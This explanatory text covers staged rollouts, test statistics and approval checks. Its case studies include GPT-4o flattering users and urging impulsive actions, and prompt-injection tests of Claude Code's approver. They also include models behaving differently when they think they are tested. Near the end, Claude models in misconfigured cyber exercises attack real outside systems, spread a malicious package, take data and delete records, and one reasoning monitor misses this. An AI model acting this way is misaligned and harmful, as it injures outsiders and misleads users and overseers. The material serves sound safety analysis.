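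*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, describes the usual sequence for a staged rollout. The supplier's own staff use the new version first. A canary deployment then gives it to a small number of customers or systems, and a controlled rollout expands from there. The agencies want teams to decide in advance what error rate they will accept, and say a team may need an automatic breaker or an emergency stop button.

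Staged rollout is easy to confuse with other ways of introducing a change.

| Practice | Who gets the change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Everyone in the end, one group at a time | Limit the damage from a fault |
| Cohort test | A limited group | Learn what the change would do for the rest |
| Pilot | One chosen team, for a fixed time | Decide whether to adopt the change |
| Reversible release | Possibly everyone at once | Make the change easy to undo |

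The first two laptops in a rollout can also serve as a cohort test, but probably a poor one, because they may differ from the other 198 and a rare fault may not appear on either. Staging still limits the damage to those two laptops while the company waits to update the rest. Making a release reversible does not limit how many laptops fail, so all 200 might fail on Monday even if the company can repair them all by Tuesday.

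### How many laptops a fault reaches

Suppose the company installs the new version on 1% of its laptops on day 0, 10% on day 2, 50% on day 5 and all of them on day 10. It stops the rollout as soon as anyone notices a fault. A laptop-day is one laptop running the faulty version for one day.

| Fault first noticed after | Laptops reached | Laptop-days, staged | Laptop-days, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
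| 1 day | 2 (1%) | 2 | 200 |
| 7 days | 100 (50%) | 264 | 1,400 |
| 12 days | 200 (100%) | 964 | 2,400 |

The seven-day figure, for example, is 2 laptops for two days, 20 for three days and 100 for two days.

A fault that nobody notices for twelve days reaches every laptop despite staging. If it erases the disk on installation, the damage depends on the number of laptops, so staging prevents none of it. If it leaks a little data every day, the damage depends more on laptop-days, and staging prevents 60% of the exposure.

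The company also has to halt the rollout quickly once someone notices a fault. A fault noticed on day 4 has reached 20 laptops, but if the company takes until day 6 to find a person who can halt the rollout, the fault will have reached 100.

Staging also delays good changes. On this schedule, the average laptop waits just over seven days for the new version. The agencies advise suppliers to consider rolling out urgent security fixes at a different speed.

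### What has to be true

A staged rollout keeps the damage small only under five conditions:

1. The fault shows early, before the rollout has gone far.
2. Someone is measuring the thing that goes wrong.
3. They can trace the signal to the change.
4. They can stop the rollout in time.
5. They can undo the harm to those the change has already reached.

A staged rollout can miss a fault that appears only after the last stage. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications, had an outage on 29 October 2025 after a faulty configuration passed the health check at every stage and spread worldwide (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). The servers crashed only afterwards, during a delayed clean-up step. Microsoft designed these rollouts to finish in 5 to 10 minutes, so a short delay was enough for the fault to get past the checks.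 Microsoft has since made servers finish processing each change before the rollout continues, so that this kind of fault shows within ten seconds. Someone who plants a malicious change can choose when it acts, so it may do nothing until the rollout is over.

The second condition fails if the company watches only for crashes while the new version makes Ana's agent draft some payments twice. The monitoring shows no problem on any laptop, so the rollout continues.

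Tracing was the difficulty when users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

- on 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and reversed this on 7 April;
- on 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and fixed it on 10 April;
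- on 16 April, it told the model to write shorter answers, and reversed this on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

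A staged rollout makes a problem easier to trace if only one change is under way, because the company can compare laptops that have the change with laptops that don't. But a company that ran ten-day rollouts one after another could make only about 36 changes a year. Most companies need more than that, so their rollouts overlap, and they have to record which machine received which change and when.

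Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, staged its software releases, starting with its own employees. But it sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, too quickly for anyone to stop them. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages that followed such changes. On 18 November 2025 the network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes.

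Cloudflare's security controls also kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. NIST warns of the same danger when staff must wait for a second approval in an emergency. In the November outage, some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed. In May, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished its work on safer configuration changes.

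Stopping a rollout doesn't undo it. When a developer halts one in Google's app store, no new users get the version, but it stays on the devices that already have it. Microsoft saved the last configuration known to work so that it could go back to it, but in the October outage the faulty configuration completed its rollout, and the system saved it as the new "last known good" version. Restoring an old version also can't reverse harm outside the software, such as a payment that a faulty agent has sent to the wrong supplier.

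### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two kinds of update the company had at the time. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files that configured the program to look for new kinds of attack. It didn't stage the release of these files, and customers who stayed a version behind on the program still received them.

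The fault began in a program version that CrowdStrike released in February, after the usual stages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new feature expected 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four files to use the feature accepted anything in the 21st position. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that specified what the 21st input had to match. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing input.

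An automated validator had passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had also relied on a test from March and the success of the earlier files.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

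Staging the file would very probably have worked, because a crash is immediate, obvious and easy to connect with a file that has just arrived. A first stage covering 1% of the affected devices would have crashed about 85,000. Releasing the file first to CrowdStrike's own Windows computers might have protected every customer. Staging the program in February couldn't have revealed the fault, because no file yet depended on the missing input.

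CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, since customers remain exposed to a new kind of attack until the file arrives. Cloudflare had a similar reason in December 2025, when it was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. But the fault in CrowdStrike's file appeared so quickly that even a half-hour first stage would have revealed it.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release these files in stages, with a waiting period after each stage. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the program can now detect repeated crashes and recover without human help. Customers can schedule updates later for their most important computers than for their test machines, or stay on a particular version of the files. Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the effects, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

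### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

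Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff and an A/B test with a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, so these impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

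The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollout finished in about a day, but the fault took about three days to become clear, so staging did almost nothing to limit exposure. A slower rollout might have helped, since OpenAI recognised the problem from early use and feedback. But more days of the same A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident, because flattery, unlike a crash, can make a new version look better than the old one.

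The expert testers were the only check that pointed to the fault. They had some of the independence of error described earlier for reviewers, because they noticed a problem the measurements missed, but they had no authority to refuse. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy to its evaluations and planned an optional early phase for users who want to give feedback. Restoring the old model stopped the flattery, but couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

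### How Anthropic released its automated approver

Anthropic took about eight months to make its automated approver the standard setting in Claude Code.

| Date in 2026 | Customers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| March | Team plan first, with Enterprise and API customers to follow | Off unless someone turns it on |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans | On by default for new sessions |
| 14 August | Enterprise plan, API and cloud platforms | Still off by default |
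| By 12 November | Every plan | On by default for interactive sessions |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the approver as a research preview, warned that it might let some risky actions through, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that an administrator at first had to approve it before a team could use it. By August it was the default for Anthropic's own staff.

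Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the August change on the day it took effect. The change applied to people who hadn't chosen a default themselves. Those who had could get a one-time prompt with the option to switch, and nothing changed where an administrator had fixed the setting. Anthropic kept the approver optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. The company planned to make the approver their default within about a month, but on 22 October it was still promising to email them first.

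The long optional stage gave Anthropic time to collect evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved the actions, and in 2.4% of those with the approver.

This supports the change but isn't conclusive, because both figures are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the approver three times as often, those sessions would have contained more serious harm overall. The people who turned the approver on early may also have used it for different work.

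Anthropic staged the release by type of customer and hasn't published what share of users each stage covered, so we can't calculate the exposure as we can for the 200 laptops. Large companies came last, which makes sense if they have the most to lose. But a developer working alone on a Pro plan got the new default months earlier, with no administrator to review it.

The approver can also make mistakes that nobody notices for a long time. A deleted database is obvious, but a developer may never learn that an agent has sent a file to the wrong place. Changing the setting back affects only later actions.

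### Who can stop a rollout

In July 2024 CrowdStrike released the faulty file, and only CrowdStrike could stop it for everyone. OpenAI built, tested, released and withdrew its GPT-4o update itself. Both companies acted once they recognised the problem. But a company that has promised a release has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence favourably, and customers who can hold back an update don't share that reason.

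CrowdStrike's customers now have this power over their own computers, and so do Claude Code's. A user can switch to another mode, and an administrator can turn the approver off for a whole organisation. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that an administrator's setting overrides a user's default. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode unless they choose otherwise. Administrators can also adopt the approver faster than Anthropic rolled it out. Garner Health, a customer, made it the default for all 550 employees. But no customer can stop the release for anyone else, even after finding a serious fault.

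A separate power to stop a change also does little if the people making the change can bypass it. Azure Front Door had another outage on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the one caused by the delayed crash. Tiwari and colleagues recount that Microsoft's automated protection system had blocked a faulty change, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up and the change spread beyond the first test sites. It reduced the service's availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since closed the bypass, so clean-up work now has to pass through the same stages and checks as other changes.

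Ana's company could require two people to start each new stage of a rollout to its own 200 laptops, but let any one person stop the rollout. If Ana wrote the change, Ben should have to review measurements she didn't select and agree before it goes from 20 laptops to 100. Either of them, or an automatic breaker, should be able to halt it alone, because a mistaken halt usually only delays the change. When the change is an urgent security fix, a halt leaves laptops exposed, so the company should have someone available to review the halt within the hour.

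## What a test on a small group can show

Suppose the new agent software has run on 20 of the company's 200 laptops for three days and none has failed. Before Ben agrees to install it on 80 more, he wants to know how many of the other 180 might fail. Some still might, because even if a fault affects one laptop in ten, a group of 20 would have no failures about 12% of the time.

If each laptop independently has a chance p of failing, the chance that none of n laptops fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ben can find the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

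If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above that limit, the test would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular software is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the software seemed before the test.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is below | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes once in 1,000 cases |
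|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

For 20 laptops the exact limit is 14%, so Ben can't rule out that 25 of the remaining 180 will fail. The last column is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Even after 500 cases, a one-in-1,000 fault will probably not have appeared. A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule also holds only if the company tests once. Software that fails in 3% of cases will handle 100 cases without a failure about 5% of the time. If Ana tests five versions with that failure rate, she has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean result to submit. Ben should therefore see the failed attempts too.

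### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses one of eight creams and gels.

Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must at first approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. In the second stage, the software sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review them weekly after they are sent. In the final stage, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the first stage at 100 patients and the second at the next 400.

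If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate would be below about 3%. If they found none in all 500, it would be below about 0.6%. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm an error could do. The most likely side effects of these medicines are redness, dryness and peeling, so an error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable. If Ana's payment agent drafted 10,000 payments a year, the same rate would mean 60 wrong payments a year.

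For Nolla to move on, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If it agrees in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

The software must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases it has to refuse or pass to a physician, such as patients who are pregnant, under 18 or severely affected. How much zero misses proves depends on how many such patients apply. If ten of the first 100 should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could narrow this range by testing the software on a few hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

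The result also depends on how the physicians count agreement. In a Utah pilot that began earlier, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with its decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* With a 95% threshold, the software would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. A useful comparison would be how often two physicians agree when neither knows the AI's decision. If they agree only 93% of the time, a 95% requirement may reward software for imitating its reviewers.

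An error counts only if a reviewer notices it. If the two physicians together catch 80% of wrong prescriptions, 100 cases with no error found provide only as much evidence as 80 would if they caught every error, and the limit rises from 3% to nearly 4%. The physicians may have no way to see some errors. A patient who leaves a pregnancy out of the form could mislead both the software and any physician who relies on the same form. The reviewers have some independence from Nolla because, according to HealthDay, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

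In the final stage, rare errors become much harder to find. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error each month, and about a 70% chance over a year. The pilot lasts one year, with up to two more if Utah renews it. Utah handles severe harm separately from the sample by requiring Nolla to report a severe reaction within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

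In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If all of them had gone well, the limit for cases of that kind would be 0.03%, far lower than the pilot could establish with 500 patients. But patients at home may take blurred photographs or misunderstand questions, and prepared cases may include few such mistakes, so the pilot is a more relevant test even though it is smaller.

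### Many sessions, few users

Ana's company could collect 1,000 test sessions quickly by asking 50 developers to use the new agent 20 times each. It would learn much less from these than from 1,000 sessions with 1,000 different people. A developer tends to have the same projects, settings and habits in every session, so an agent that works for her on Monday will probably work for her on Tuesday too.

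The within-user correlation measures this. It is 0 if one session reveals nothing about the same user's other sessions, and 1 if all of a user's sessions turn out alike. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The total for a user with m sessions has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation. With independent sessions the variance would be mσ², so correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of sessions by that factor gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative. For 20 sessions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and 1,000 / 6.7 is about 149.

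| Users | Sessions each | Total sessions | Worth, in independent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |

If nothing fails in the 1,000 sessions from 50 developers, the limit is therefore roughly 2%, not 0.3%. Asking the same developers for ten times as many sessions barely helps, because 50 users with this correlation can never give more information than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent sessions. The company would learn more by recruiting another 50 developers.

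Ben can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every score is zero. He has to estimate it from earlier failures or assume a cautious value. For Nolla, the simplest precaution is to count patients, because the software can issue renewals as well as first prescriptions, and 500 prescriptions might come from far fewer than 500 people.

Repeating a test case has the same drawback. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's automated approver with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind would be below about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%. The correct limit is probably between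 these figures. The result is still good, since 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

### Comparing two groups

A failure rate is hard to judge without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In Anthropic's flagged sessions, for comparison, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated approver.

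A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages are for harm graded 7 or above, but Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it examined, so the result doesn't depend on that cutoff.

The sessions with the approver could differ from the others in several ways besides the approver:

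- **The work.** Users who followed Anthropic's advice on isolated environments and high-stakes changes would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval.
- **The users.** The people who chose to turn the approver on may have been more skilled, or more careful in other ways.
- **The length of the sessions.** Agents can work for longer with the approver, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session. This would make the approver look worse than it is.
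- **The flagging.** The safety systems may have flagged more harmless sessions in one group than in the other.
- **The grading.** If the grading model tends to overlook the same dangers as the approver, it will miss some of the harm that the approver let through.

A difference in the type of work could produce the whole gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and in 1% of the rest, regardless of who approves the actions. If 59% of the manual sessions involve live systems, the manual rate is 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1%, or 6.3%. If only 16% of the approver's sessions do, its rate is 2.4%, less than half the manual rate, even though the approver prevented no harm.

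Such a large difference in the work seems unlikely, so the approver probably caused some of the gap. The test with 1,053 people supports this, since the people and the approver judged the same commands. But the flagged sessions don't show how much of the gap the approver caused. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the approver complete about 25% more pull requests, since they may already have been the busier developers.

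Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. If Anthropic drew lots to decide which users got the approver, both groups would have roughly the same proportion of skilled users and dangerous projects. Any remaining imbalance would be due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. Random assignment also balances differences nobody has thought of, which adjusting the results afterwards cannot do.

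Anthropic would have to assign the groups at random before anyone flagged a session, and then compare all the sessions in each group or a random sample from each. Otherwise the approver might affect which sessions get flagged, and the groups would differ again. It should also keep each user in one group, because somebody who switches back and forth may carry habits from one setting to the other.

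A test would need about 430 independent sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 6.3% against 2.4%. If each user contributed 20 sessions, with a within-user correlation of 0.3, it would need about 2,900 sessions in each group. Serious harm is presumably much rarer among ordinary sessions than among flagged ones, so a test on ordinary sessions would need many more. Random assignment also raises an ethical problem if Anthropic already has good reason to think one group will suffer more harm.

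### From the group to everyone else

Even a well-run test describes only the people and cases in it. If 500 patients come to no harm, a company can expect harm to be rare among the next 50,000 only if:

- the later users are similar to those in the test;
- they bring similar tasks;
- nobody changes the agent;
- no adversary is waiting for the test to end;
- the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

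Nolla's adviser hopes the software will treat patients as young as 13. The current pilot excludes everyone under 18, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about patients under 18. Similarly, Anthropic's flagged sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A bank with confidential code may be less likely to agree, and its sessions may carry different risks.

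Utah has tightened a test that combined different tasks. Doctronic's software could originally qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of AI Policy now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group might have supplied only ten of the 250 prescriptions, and ten cases without errors are consistent with an error rate of up to 26% in that group. With 250 cases without errors, the upper limit is 1.2%.

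The company should restart its count of cases whenever the model changes, unless it has evidence that the change didn't matter. If reviewers check 100 cases a month and the supplier replaces the model every two months, the company never has more than 200 cases for the current version, so its limit can't fall below 1.5%, however many years it uses the agent.

Failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks because an attacker can choose inputs that cause failures. Someone who knows about a fault may be able to trigger it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million requests. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's software under adversarial use, though the state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.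 A pilot with honest patients measures only the risk to typical users. Trajectory Labs' test did include attackers, but their attacks had been refined against an older Claude model, and attacks refined against the current one might succeed more often.

A company also cannot assume that an agent behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. Anthropic found in September 2026 that its models' behavior could depend on whether they took their surroundings to be real. A test might therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

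### When the test does the damage

Anthropic made that finding while investigating four incidents in which its own tests had harmed outsiders. The tests were cybersecurity exercises, all built by an outside partner, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the partner's environments were misconfigured and connected it to the real internet.

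In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

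Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. But it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do.

Everyone seems to have relied on the false belief that the environment was closed. A second person who approved the exercise by reading its instructions would have believed it too, so an independent approver would have had to examine the environment itself.

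| What to check | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A program inside the environment tries to reach the internet and fails | The models could reach the internet in all four incidents |
| The instructions list the systems the model may attack | None of the instructions did |
| No fictional target shares a name with a real organisation | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company |
| The model has a way to abandon the task | The early Claude Opus 4.6 had none that worked |
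| Someone watches the run and can stop it | Runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found a January incident only in August |

The connection check is the most valuable, and it takes almost no time compared with a run of ten hours or more. Someone other than the partner should design it, and the system should repeat it at the start of every run, because a later change to the network could reopen the connection. The approval should lapse when the configuration changes, as with Ben's approval of build 7.

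Whoever monitors the run also needs evidence that the model hasn't influenced. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's automated approver would have blocked two of the three incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

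Reading a sample of past runs would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic found the first three incidents, spanning six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Reading 1,000 of those at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The fourth incident was in transcripts the search had left out, so reading all 141,000 wouldn't have revealed it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

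An approver can't require isolation for every test, because some tests need the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A connection check would have found only the access they intended. For such tests, the approver has to ask which outside systems the model may contact, what it may do to them, and whether something other than the model's own judgement enforces those limits.
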